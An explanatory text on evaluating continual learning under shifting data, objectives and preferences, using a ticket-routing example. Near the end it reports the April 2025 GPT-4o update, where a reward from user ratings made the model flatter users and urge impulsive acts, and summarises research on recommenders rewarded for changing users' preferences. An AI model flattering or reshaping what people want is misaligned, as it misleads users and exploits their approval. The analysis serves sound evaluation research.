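With a finished dataset, all the images of a task are available at once, so the learner can go over them any number of times. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) list multiple passes and access to the whole task as standard features of continual learning. They contrast this with test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts itself to unlabeled inputs while in use and processes each batch only once. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) argues that a test with unlimited passes can't show whether a learner is efficient.

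The test examples usually come from the same pool as well, although *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) recommends testing on data that has shifted. Suppose the ticket firm releases its mobile app at the start of month 6. The classifier gets 92% of held-out month 5 tickets right. In month 6, a tenth of the tickets are about the app, and it gets only 40% of those right, so its accuracy for the month is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 87%. Testing only on month 5 tickets would miss this drop, however many the firm held out.

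A finite pool also gives the run a known end, which some training methods use. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* points out that one common way of setting the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights, needs to know when training will stop. Cosine decay is a schedule of this kind. It multiplies the initial rate at step t of a run of T steps by:

½ · (1 + cos(π·t/T))

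If the ticket firm planned a single schedule for twelve months, the factor at the start of month 12 would be 0.017, so the classifier would train on a product released that month at less than 2% of the original learning rate. The same schedule might do very well on a benchmark with no new material near the end.

Researchers still use the small datasets. *DuoCL* (2026) tests a new online method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as well as CLEAR and CLOC. Using both kinds is reasonable, as long as nobody assumes that a result on the CIFAR datasets will hold on CLEAR and CLOC.

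### What a memory of 2,000 examples can hold

CLOC, the stream of photographs labeled by location, contains 39 million images in chronological order, spanning nine years. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) gives its replay methods a default memory of 2,000 images for CIFAR-100. The table shows what a memory of that size would amount to on three streams. The second stream is a run of *Infinite dSprites*, a generator of artificial shapes, with 500 tasks of ten shapes each.

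| Stream | Training images | Share held by 2,000 images | Stored images per class | Memory needed to hold 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 4% | 20 | 2,000 |
| *Infinite dSprites*, 500 tasks | 3 million | 0.07% | 0.4 | 120,000 |
| CLOC | 39 million | 0.005% | 2.8 | 1.56 million |

CLOC averages about 12,000 images a day. A memory of 2,000 images would cover about four hours if it held the most recent ones. A random sample of the same size from the whole stream would include fewer than two images for every three days.

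The share of examples stored can mislead on its own, because a random sample of 2,000 tickets describes a stable mix about equally well whether it comes from 50,000 tickets or 39 million. An opinion poll likewise doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. A small share becomes a problem when new classes or conditions accumulate, because the memory then holds fewer examples of each. It is therefore better to compare a benchmark with a deployment by the number of examples stored per class or condition.

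Methods that treat the memory as a representative sample of the whole dataset depend most on the ratio of memory size to dataset size. iCaRL relies on class averages, and an average of two or three photographs represents a city or a region poorly. GDumb keeps a class-balanced memory and trains a new model on that alone. It does well on several artificial benchmarks, where a few per cent of the data represents the whole fairly well, but it falls short of other baselines on CLEAR. EWC and LwF store no images, so this ratio doesn't affect them, though long streams cause them other difficulties.

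*Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* compared memories of 40,000, 4 million and 39 million images on CLOC and found that the largest was not always the best. This may be because most images in a complete memory are years old, while online accuracy depends on classifying current ones. Later researchers have questioned how well online accuracy on CLOC measures learning. On Split CIFAR-100, a memory of every past image would perform almost as well as joint training, so results on that benchmark would not show that storing more images could do harm.

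### When old cases return

Forgetting is easy to measure in most class-incremental tests because no class comes back. If a class does return, the learner's final accuracy on it reflects both what it retained and what it relearned. Two learners can then get the same score even if one remembered the class throughout and the other forgot it and relearned it shortly before the test.

Recurrence also changes which methods are worth using. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) calls the return of old tasks "implicit replay", because seeing them again partly replaces storing them in memory. In its test, a model first trains on one collection of tasks, then receives a stream that switches at random between that collection and two unfamiliar ones. The model gets no signal when the task changes. Its score is cumulative accuracy, so it can forget something and still score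 well if it recovers quickly.

The probability α that a task continues for another step controls the speed of change. A task lasts 1/(1−α) steps on average, which is 50 steps when α is 0.98 and 10 steps when it is 0.90. The results below use two image collections. In one, Synbols, the model usually has to recognise characters but sometimes fonts in the same images, so the test also contains real concept drift.

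The methods build on MAML, which learns starting weights that let a model learn a new task in a few updates. MAML keeps those starting weights fixed during the stream, while Continual-MAML continues to update them. MetaBGD is a similar method with added protection against forgetting. The table gives cumulative accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Synbols, 50-step tasks | Synbols, 10-step tasks | Tiered-ImageNet, 50-step tasks | Tiered-ImageNet, 10-step tasks |
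|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no pretraining | 59.6 | 27.5 | 44.5 | 22.7 |
| MetaBGD | 72.5 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 46.8 |
| Continual-MAML, basic version | 74.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 53.7 |
| MAML, fixed starting weights | 71.2 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Continual-MAML, complete version | 86.3 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 |

The basic Continual-MAML beats MetaBGD in all four columns, and dropping the protection against forgetting cut computation by 80%. A method that protects against forgetting can lose when old tasks return and the learner receives the correct answers immediately. The ranking also depends on how often tasks change. On Tiered-ImageNet, the complete Continual-MAML is almost ten points ahead of MAML when tasks last 50 steps but seven points behind when they last 10, although its results in the 10-step setting varied widely between runs. One of its extra features keeps adapting to the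 current task until it detects a change, which is less useful when tasks change every ten steps.

*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* stays closer to the familiar benchmarks. Its generators build streams from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in which classes can return. The streams range from class-incremental, where each class appears once, to domain-incremental, and some have 500 steps. The paper also proposes a replay method that accounts for how often each class has appeared, and reports that it outperforms replay methods not designed for repetition. These streams relax non-backtracking but keep the finite world assumption. Dividing CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images among 500 steps leaves only 100 new images per step, so a longer stream soon has to reuse images.

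For the ticket firm, the value of retention depends on how long the firm goes without receiving a given kind of ticket. Suppose 15% of tickets are about passwords. The firm gets 1,500 of these every month, so the monthly update would keep training the classifier on them even without a memory. Now suppose 300 customers ask about their annual statements each January and nobody does for the rest of the year. If accuracy on these tickets is 90% after one January's update but has fallen to 60% by the next January, the classifier misroutes 120 of them instead of 30 before the next update can retrain it.

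A memory of 5,000 tickets chosen at random from the year would hold about 750 on passwords and 12 or 13 on annual statements. The firm should store more of the rarer kind than that. When it tests a method, it should record how long each kind of ticket has been absent, the accuracy on that kind when it returns, and the accuracy after the next update. The accuracy on return measures retention, and the difference between the two accuracies shows how much the learner had to relearn.

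### Streams long enough to reveal a failure

Many tests are still short. The supervised benchmarks in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), for example, have five or ten tasks each. Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues built an image generator to test learning over hundreds of tasks (*Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, 2023). It draws a random outline, fills it in, paints one half black so that the shape's orientation is visible, and shows it in different sizes, positions and orientations. In their main test, each of the 500 tasks has 6,000 training images of ten new shapes, and no shape returns in a later task.

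Three methods that restrict changes to the network, including EWC and LwF, deteriorated rapidly after only ten tasks. Replay lasted longer but also declined, even with a memory of 20,000 images and twice the computing of the other methods. The size of the memory stayed the same while its contents became thinner:

| After | Training images so far | Share in memory | Stored images per shape |
|---|---|---|---|
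| 10 tasks | 60,000 | 33% | 200 |
| 50 tasks | 300,000 | 6.7% | 40 |
| 500 tasks | 3 million | 0.7% | 4 |

Accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks. In a test of only ten tasks, replay would have had a third of all the data to draw on, and little would have seemed wrong. Dziadzio and colleagues add that a growing memory would only postpone the problem, because a learner with a fixed computing budget could revisit a smaller and smaller fraction of that memory.

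Some of the decline may not be forgetting. The model chooses among ten shapes after the first task and among 5,000 after the last, so each classification becomes harder. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of ten-way choices would help separate the two effects.

One method, by Dziadzio and colleagues, did keep its accuracy. It trains a network to work out how far a shape has been moved, turned and resized, then returns the shape to a standard position and compares it with one stored picture of each known shape. After 200 tasks, with all the old pictures still in memory, it could recognise 1,000 new shapes from one picture each with 93% accuracy. But its training data included the exact size, position and rotation of the shape in every image, along with a standard picture of every shape. Photographs rarely come with this information, and Dziadzio and colleagues present the method as a proof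 of concept.

Models that adapt without labels can also fail on long streams by reinforcing their own mistakes. Tent, an early method of test-time adaptation, adjusts an image classifier to make its predictions more confident, even when they are wrong. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as collapsed when its accuracy drops below that of the same pretrained model with no adaptation.

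The usual test, CIN-C, joins 15 copies of the ImageNet validation set, each with a different type of corruption such as blur or noise, for a total of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built a longer one, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run. CCC applies two corruptions to each image and slowly strengthens one while weakening the other. At each step, they set the mixture to keep an unadapted model's accuracy close to a target, so that a fall in the score isn't just the result of harder images. The targets are 34%, 17% and 2% for the easy, medium and hard versions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 image classifier.

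| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA roughly double the unadapted model's accuracy on CIN-C, but both fall below it on CCC-Medium. EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, avoids this drop with this classifier. With a different type of network, a vision transformer, EATA beat the unadapted model on CIN-C, by 44.4% to 40.1%, but fell below it on CCC-Medium, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%.

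RDumb uses the same loss as ETA but returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. This works because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. RDumb beat every method designed to adapt continually, even though it regularly discards everything it has learned. This reflects poorly on those methods, but it also shows that remembering a corruption from a million images ago does little to improve a method's score on this benchmark.

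CIN-C and CCC differ in more than length. If the table's figures are averages over whole runs, as their label suggests, ETA's 1.1% on CCC-Medium means it averaged at most about 11% over the first 750,000 of 7.5 million images, so it collapsed within the length of CIN-C. The two tests have similar average difficulty, so the gradual changes or the combined corruptions probably contributed. CoTTA is a better example of the effect of length, since its accuracy was already falling when CIN-C ended, though it was still above the unadapted model. A long run doesn't guarantee collapse, since ETA stayed above the unadapted model through all 7.5 million images of CCC-Easy.

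CCC still draws on a finite pool of images. Press and colleagues describe a process that generates long streams without repeating images, but it works by cropping, flipping and corrupting the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. Each picture therefore appears about 150 times per run in altered form. This reuse does less harm than it would in a supervised test, because the model never receives the labels and cannot memorise them. However, the stream never contains a new kind of object.

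*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds the same long-run problem on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, where images differ in style, such as drawings and paintings, instead of being artificially corrupted. It also finds that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and argues that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. In a system where each error is serious, those drops would be unacceptable even if average accuracy were good.

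### Losing the ability to learn

A learner may also fail on a long stream without forgetting anything, if it gradually loses the ability to learn new information. Dohare and colleagues, among others, have documented this loss of plasticity in work published between 2021 and 2024. A network with this problem learns its hundredth task less well than it would have learned the same task at the start.

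The diagonal of the accuracy matrix can show this loss. But tasks differ in difficulty, so the experimenter also needs a reference. One option is to train a new network on each task, with the same data and number of updates, and subtract the continual learner's accuracy from the new network's. If the difference grows along the stream, the learner is losing plasticity. If the learner was pretrained, each reference network needs to start from the same pretrained weights, because a randomly initialised network would be at a disadvantage.

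Short tests are poor at detecting slow losses in accuracy. If accuracy on each new task were 0.1 percentage points lower than on the one before, the drop would be about one point after ten tasks, which could easily be chance, and about 50 points after 500. Final average accuracy would still not identify the cause, because it combines retention of old tasks with learning of new ones.

Protecting old weights may reduce forgetting but make new learning harder, while resetting weights can restore the ability to learn but erase old knowledge. Not every decline over a long run is forgetting, so a test should report accuracy on each task right after training on it (the diagonal of the accuracy matrix) alongside later accuracy on old tasks.

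### Worlds larger than the learner

These experiments show that methods can fail as a stream gets longer. Some researchers go further and argue that a test should have no point at which the learner could reasonably stop learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, attribute the big world hypothesis to Javed and Sutton (2024). The hypothesis is that real environments exceed what any learner can represent. A learner with limited memory cannot store everything that might be useful, so it must keep choosing what to store and what to discard.

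Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this idea into two criteria for artificial environments. They define a learner's capacity c as the most information about its past that it can hold at any time. Its error is the average gap between its predictions and those of an observer who remembers the entire past. L(c) is the lowest error that any learner of capacity c can achieve.

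The first criterion is that extra capacity should always bring a substantial improvement. For some positive k, the lowest error should follow a power law, up to constant factors:

L(c) = Θ(1/c^k)

When k is 1, a learner needs ten times the capacity to cut its error to a tenth, and another tenfold increase brings the same proportional gain. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with existing benchmarks, where networks past a certain size gain less and less from added capacity. For example, joint training already comes close to a perfect score on Split MNIST, so a larger network has little room to improve.

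The second criterion is that the best learner of any finite capacity should never stop learning, meaning that new observations keep changing what it stores throughout the stream. Permuted MNIST with an endless supply of permutations also requires endless learning, but because each permutation is new even to an observer with perfect memory. Kumar and colleagues prefer an environment whose rules such an observer would eventually know, and which remains unpredictable to the learner only because the learner cannot store enough of the past.

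Limited capacity alone does not make endless learning necessary. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that if every part of the past is equally informative about the future, a learner whose memory is full could ignore a new observation and do just as well as if it had replaced old information with it. The argument must therefore also assume that the information most useful for prediction changes over time. This is plausible for news, traffic and customer requests, but whether it holds depends on the stream, not on the learner's size.

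Kumar and colleagues also prove that total error divides into two parts, forgetting and "implasticity". Forgetting is discarded information that would have improved the learner's later predictions. Implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the learner failed to absorb. If nobody will ask about the old refund policy again, the ticket router can discard it without any forgetting in this sense. Backward transfer measured on the old labels would still count this as a loss.

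The big-world argument does not apply everywhere. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a program that has solved checkers and has nothing to gain from further learning. They argue that a fixed policy is enough when the environment is within the learner's capacity and resources, and that a system should keep learning when the environment exceeds them and feedback is still available. Their examples of such systems include Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, a stream as long as CLOC would last less than two and a half hours.

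The ticket router probably needs continual updates for a simpler reason. Even an unlimited learner could not have predicted from month 5's records what customers would ask about an app released in month 6. But a modern text classifier may easily have the capacity to learn from 120,000 short tickets a year. If so, the firm has to keep training it, but the classifier doesn't need to forget old knowledge that is still correct.

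### What an unlimited generator can leave out

Kumar and colleagues illustrate their criteria with Rule 110, a simple program that updates a row of cells. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting row and enough space, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The learner sees only part of the row and has to predict what comes next. In a small experiment, making the network deeper reduced error roughly as the first criterion requires. This result can support the power law only over the range of sizes tested.

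Rule 110 takes little compute and can produce an endless variety of patterns, but the patterns don't represent anything. A method that predicts them well shows that it can manage limited memory in one abstract setting, not that it would learn to route questions about a payment plug-in. Dziadzio and colleagues accept that their shapes are simplistic, and defend them as a minimum that any lifelong learner should pass before it attempts harder data. That is a fair use of the test, because failure on endless simple shapes is a reason to doubt a method, even though success is much weaker evidence that the method would be useful elsewhere.

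A small set of rules can also generate unlimited inputs. Every shape in *Infinite dSprites* moves, turns and changes size in the same way, and the successful method worked by learning those changes once. Its designers knew the rules and built them into the method. In this respect, the benchmark still makes the finite world assumption, with a fixed set of transformations in place of a fixed set of images. A deployment is open in a stronger sense if new kinds of variation appear, as when customers start attaching screenshots to tickets that used to be plain text.

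Recorded streams complement generated ones, though they always end. CLOC, for example, contains changes that nobody designed, and an evaluator can at least check whether performance is still falling when the recording stops. If it is, the final score depends on the length of the recording as much as on the method. The same check applies to a generated stream, which the experimenter can also extend.

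The ticket firm can combine the two approaches. It should first run each method through all its dated records, testing on each new month before training on it. It should record accuracy on each new product's first month of tickets separately, because these tickets are too small a share of the total to show clearly in the average. It can then extend the stream with artificial product launches, for example by removing all tickets about an existing product from the early years and introducing them later. Repeating old months under new dates would also lengthen the run and might expose a slow loss of plasticity, but it would not test how a method handles unfamiliar tickets.

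The same test should include two simple baselines. The first is the January classifier with no updates, which shows whether a method has collapsed. The second restarts from the January classifier every month and trains on the latest three months of tickets, much as RDumb repeatedly resets to its original weights. A continual learning method that can't beat the second baseline isn't gaining anything from the older months. The firm can also repeat the test with a larger classifier. If accuracy hardly changes, capacity probably isn't limiting the system, and better labels for the first few hundred tickets about each new product may help more than a better way of deciding what to forget.

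## Testing when the objective changes

The ticket firm's change in month 8 is an example of criterion drift. The tickets and their correct queues stay the same, but the firm now weights mistakes by their consequences.

Suppose a mistake on an urgent ticket now costs 10 and any other mistake costs 1. The firm tests two classifiers on the same 100 tickets:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on urgent tickets | 5 | 1 |
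| Other mistakes | 3 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Cost | 53 | 21 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes, but model B's weighted total is less than half as large. If an urgent mistake counts w times as much as any other, the totals are 5w + 3 for model A and w + 11 for model B. The firm doesn't need to know the exact weight, because model B is better whenever w is above 2. Managers who would set it at 10 and at 50 should therefore choose the same model. The small sample is a bigger worry, because a difference between five urgent mistakes and one can easily arise by chance. The firm could run both models on a full month of 10,000 tickets. At the same error rates and a weight of 10, the totals would be 5,300 for model A and 2,100 for model B.

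The firm can also rescore earlier months under the new costs if it saved every prediction rather than only the accuracy figures.

### How criterion drift differs from real concept drift

Lesort and colleagues suggest that algorithms might handle criterion drift and real concept drift in the same way, since both change the expected behaviour. This is reasonable as far as forgetting is concerned, because retraining a network for a new objective or on new labels may overwrite weights that its earlier behaviour depended on.

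But the two kinds of drift need different fixes. When the refund policy changed, every refund request in the replay memory had the wrong label. In month 8 every stored label is still correct, so the firm can keep the whole memory and retrain on it with more weight on urgent tickets.

It may not need to retrain at all. Suppose the classifier gives a ticket a 15% probability of being an urgent outage report, which belongs in Technical, and an 85% probability of being an ordinary billing question. If all mistakes count equally, the ticket should go to Billing. Under the new costs, sending it to Billing has an expected cost of 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, and sending it to Technical has an expected cost of 0.85. In a choice between these two queues, Technical is better whenever the probability p of an urgent outage satisfies:

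10p > 1 − p

This is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The firm can apply the rule on the day the costs change, provided the probabilities are accurate, meaning, for example, that about 15% of tickets given a 15% probability are urgent. With this rule, model A might cost less than model B, so the firm should apply the rule to both models before choosing one. No such rule would have corrected the old classifier's predictions for refund requests, because the classifier's probabilities described the old policy.

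The comparison also depends on what information the learner has about the change. An algorithm that switches its own loss already has this information. In the ticket firm, managers make the change, and the learner has the information only if someone enters the new costs. If the learner only receives a penalty after each mistake, it has to infer the new objective, much as it would have to infer a new policy from new labels.

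The distinction is especially hard to draw in reinforcement learning, where the agent receives rewards as part of its experience. Lesort and colleagues treat fixed labels and fixed rewards as one assumption and a constant objective function as another. On this reading, an agent that always maximises its total reward has a constant objective even if the rewards change. An evaluator should therefore state whether the learner receives the new objective itself, a signal that something has changed, or only the consequences of its actions.

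### Changing rewards in reinforcement learning

Experimenters can change an agent's goal by changing its rewards while leaving the rest of its environment alone. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) review tests of this kind in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Of the ten desirable properties they list for a continually learning agent, the closest to the firm's problem is the ability to weigh delays, competing objectives and risks against one another and to revise the balance as priorities change. They rate 19 existing evaluations, chosen as representative rather than complete. Only two cover this property even partially: a suite with several objectives and a set of multi-agent games called Melting Pot.

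Some tests supply the objective. CHORES, part of the CORA benchmark, gives the agent its current goal, so it tests whether the agent can learn to achieve changing goals but not whether it can work out which goal applies. In Lifelong Hopper and Lifelong Ant, a simulated robot has to move at a target speed that changes during one uninterrupted run. The agent receives the current reward function but no separate signal when the target changes.

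The multi-objective suite adds new objectives over time and can withdraw the rewards for old ones. It tests the agent under different weightings of all the objectives so far. Meinert and colleagues report that the method CORe3 maintained its performance on earlier objectives after their rewards disappeared. It had learned to predict the missing rewards and kept training on those predictions. The suite also measures the Pareto front, which is the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. If models A and B were the only candidates, both would be on the front, because A makes fewer ordinary mistakes and B makes fewer urgent ones. Reporting both counts lets readers apply any weights.

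An objective can also change in how much it values the future. Many agents multiply a reward that is d steps away by γ^d, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Meinert and colleagues consider a plan that brings an immediate benefit B but makes a penalty C unavoidable d steps later. The agent prefers this plan to a safe alternative worth zero whenever:

B > γ^d · C

Suppose a plan gives an agent an immediate benefit of 1 and a penalty of 100 after 50 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty counts as about 0.5, so the agent accepts the plan. With γ at 0.99, it counts as about 60, so the agent refuses. An evaluator who changes γ during a test therefore changes the objective, even if the rewards stay the same.

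In other tests, the agent has to discover the new rewards. *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2023) splits an agent's estimate of future reward into a permanent part that changes slowly and a transient part that adapts quickly. One of its tests used a six-by-six grid with two goals, worth +1 and −1, whose rewards swapped every 50 episodes. The agent was told when a swap happened. An ordinary agent needed many attempts to correct its old estimates, and one that erased its estimates at each swap had to learn from scratch. The agent with the split estimate needed comparatively few attempts.

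Anand and Precup also prove that, in a simple setting, the permanent part settles at the average value across tasks. In a test where two goals were worth 5 and 0 and then swapped values, that average would be about 2.5 for each. An agent that starts from the average has to correct each estimate by 2.5, while one that has fully learned the old rewards has to correct each by 5. The proof assumes that the tasks come from a fixed set, so the advantage may not extend to rewards unlike those in past tasks.

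In a repeat of the two-goal test, the agent was not told when the goals swapped. It instead updated its permanent part at regular intervals, and overall performance changed only marginally even when those intervals were far from the true interval between swaps. Announcing the change was therefore not essential in this small test, where the same two sets of rewards kept alternating.

Jelly Bean World is a larger test with unannounced changes. An agent moves around an endless grid collecting three types of item, and the rewards for them change every 150,000 steps in a run of 2.1 million. The split agent earned more reward per step than the alternatives, while DQN, a standard agent, got worse over the run. Giving DQN a large replay memory made it worse at following the changes because its stored experiences were out of date. The ticket firm has the same problem with old refund requests in memory.

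The reward rate in Jelly Bean World shows how quickly an agent recovers, but Meinert and colleagues observe that it does not separately measure what the agent retains from earlier phases. The fixed interval between changes is another limitation because an agent could in principle learn to expect the next change. Varying the interval would prevent this.

| Test | What changes | What the agent receives |
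|---|---|---|
| CHORES | The current goal | The new goal |
| Lifelong Hopper and Ant | The target speed | The new reward function |
| Multi-objective suite | Which objectives supply rewards | A signal at each change, and the weights to apply |
| Two-goal grid, announced version | Which goal has the higher reward | A signal at each change, then rewards |
| Jelly Bean World | The reward for each type of item | Rewards only |

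When the same observation calls for incompatible actions under different objectives, an agent may score poorly after a change of reward because it has lost the old behaviour, or because it still has the behaviour but has not identified which objective applies. In work described by Meinert and colleagues, Kessler and colleagues separated these failures by storing each behaviour in its own output layer and using rewards to select one during the test. An evaluator can make a similar check by testing an agent with and without telling it the current objective. If telling it restores performance, the agent had not forgotten the behaviour.

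Another test, LoCA, changes a reward in one part of an environment and checks whether the agent also changes its behaviour in places it has not revisited. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their surroundings, adapted poorly. A large replay memory preserved the old reward, but clearing the memory made the agents forget their predictions for places they had not revisited. The ticket firm can avoid this dilemma because its managers know what they changed, whereas an agent that has only rewards to go by must work out which memories are still valid.

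### Preferences that move

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model to favour answers of that kind. Preferences may change while developers are still collecting these comparisons. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, model this by making the reward r depend on the time t. The probability that people prefer answer a to answer a′ for prompt x is then:

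P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(x,a,t) − r(x,a′,t))

The function σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Standard methods leave out t, so they weight old and new comparisons equally and treat any contradictions between them as noise. When preferences change, the developer's objective changes, and this appears in the learner's data as real concept drift because the correct choice between the same two answers is now different.

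Son and colleagues give older comparisons less weight by multiplying the loss on each one by γ^(T−t−1), where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ again lies between 0 and 1. They tested this on comparisons spread over 100 time steps, with γ at 0.95. If preferences switch at step 81, 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, and these carry about 65% of the total weight. If preferences switch at step 51, 50% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, and these carry about 93%.

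Son and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model, on preferences that came from one scoring model before a switch and from another after it. When most preferences changed and the switch came late, their discounted method beat the standard ones by as much as 20%. It matched the standard method when preferences did not change. In a separate test, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method chose the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the standard methods.

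Adding the time step to each prompt did not help meaningfully. This does not rule out using dates to keep old and new answers apart, because the test used only step 101, which the model had never seen in training. Extrapolating to a new date is harder than recalling what people preferred on an old one.

These experiments show that discounting can work when old preferences become misleading, but they don't show how fast real preferences change, because all the drift was simulated. Discounting by age also reduces the influence of every old example, including those that are still correct. If the ticket firm discounted its records this way, its classifier would learn less from last January's questions about annual statements, which return each year.

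Son and colleagues also derive an upper limit on regret, which they define as the difference in expected reward between the best model for current preferences and the trained model. For a simplified class of models, this limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. The usual rate for methods that assume fixed rewards is n^(−1/2), which requires only four times as many comparisons. A model may do better than these limits in practice.

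Scoring against current preferences seems natural when people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the model, but it is harder to justify if the model can influence what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100.

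Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories three times. If his preferences at each moment determine the score, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If his original preferences determine it throughout, the total is −300. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly use the first scoring method, which rewards them for changing people's preferences.

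Always using the original preferences causes other problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and might prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways to define the right objective when preferences change and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it may recommend doing nothing.

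A better formula can't settle whose judgement should count, but an evaluator can at least show the problem by scoring the same interactions under a person's initial, current and final preferences. If the score under current preferences rises while the score under initial preferences falls, the evaluator should check whether the system has become more helpful or has changed what the person wants.

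Most tests give the learner its preferences, so they don't show whether it could infer them. Meinert and colleagues describe a method by Deschamps and colleagues that adapts a network of fixed size to changing preferences, including some that no weighted sum can express. A limit is one such preference. The ticket firm might accept any number of minor mistakes as long as no more than 1% of urgent tickets were misrouted. Here too, the experimenter gives the learner its current preferences.

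### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong when developers change a training signal but not their tests. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

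OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

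Invented numbers show how adding a signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the original reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the original reward has a weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

Frank: 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once w exceeds one third. The developer has changed only the relative weight of the two measures, as the ticket firm did in month 8. The replies and their scores on each measure stay the same.

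The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that neither OpenAI's standard evaluations nor its small user tests detected the problem, and that no test specifically targeted excessive agreeableness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers were told to focus on tone and style. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, had positive results.

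Those positive results were weak evidence of safety. The new training signal partly rewarded users' immediate approval, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well. OpenAI could have tested every version without relying on whether users liked the reply, for example by asking the same factual questions twice, once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the opinion changed the answer.

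The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can know the training signal has changed and still miss the resulting behaviour. The problem could arise again with each new version, and Willison (2025) notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already had five major updates. The case does not isolate the effect of the new ratings, because other changes coincided with them, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy worse. The case also does not show that the model changed users' lasting preferences, as in Bob's case.

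### Announcing the change and scoring the response

An evaluator has to decide what to tell the learner about the change. In the ticket firm, managers will know when they change the costs, so a realistic test should supply the new cost table. To also measure how well the learner infers an objective, the evaluator can repeat the test on the same tickets, once with only the date of the change and once with neither the date nor the costs. The learner still needs some feedback in these versions, such as the cost of each mistake, because otherwise nothing in its experience would distinguish month 8 from month 7.

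Old objectives should remain testable even when nobody expects to use them again. Replacing model A with model B lowers accuracy from 92% to 88%, but it also lowers the cost under the new criterion from 53 to 21. A test that used only the old criterion would record four points of forgetting. The firm should report both results but count the drop in accuracy as a failure only if it still needs the old behaviour. It should also save each version of the classifier, its predicted probabilities, and the type of every mistake for later comparisons.

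Final cost alone does not show how the learner performed while adjusting. Cumulative regret includes this period by adding up the extra cost compared with a reference model. If the objective changes in month s and the test ends in month T:

Regret = Σ_{t=s..T} [cost of learner in month t − cost of reference in month t]

A suitable reference is a classifier that has the new costs from the first day. Suppose it costs 2,100 a month, and two learners infer the new costs from monthly records:

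| Month | Reference | Learner E | Learner F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,100 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 9 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| 11 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| 12 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| Regret by the end of month 12 | 0 | 4,800 | 4,000 |

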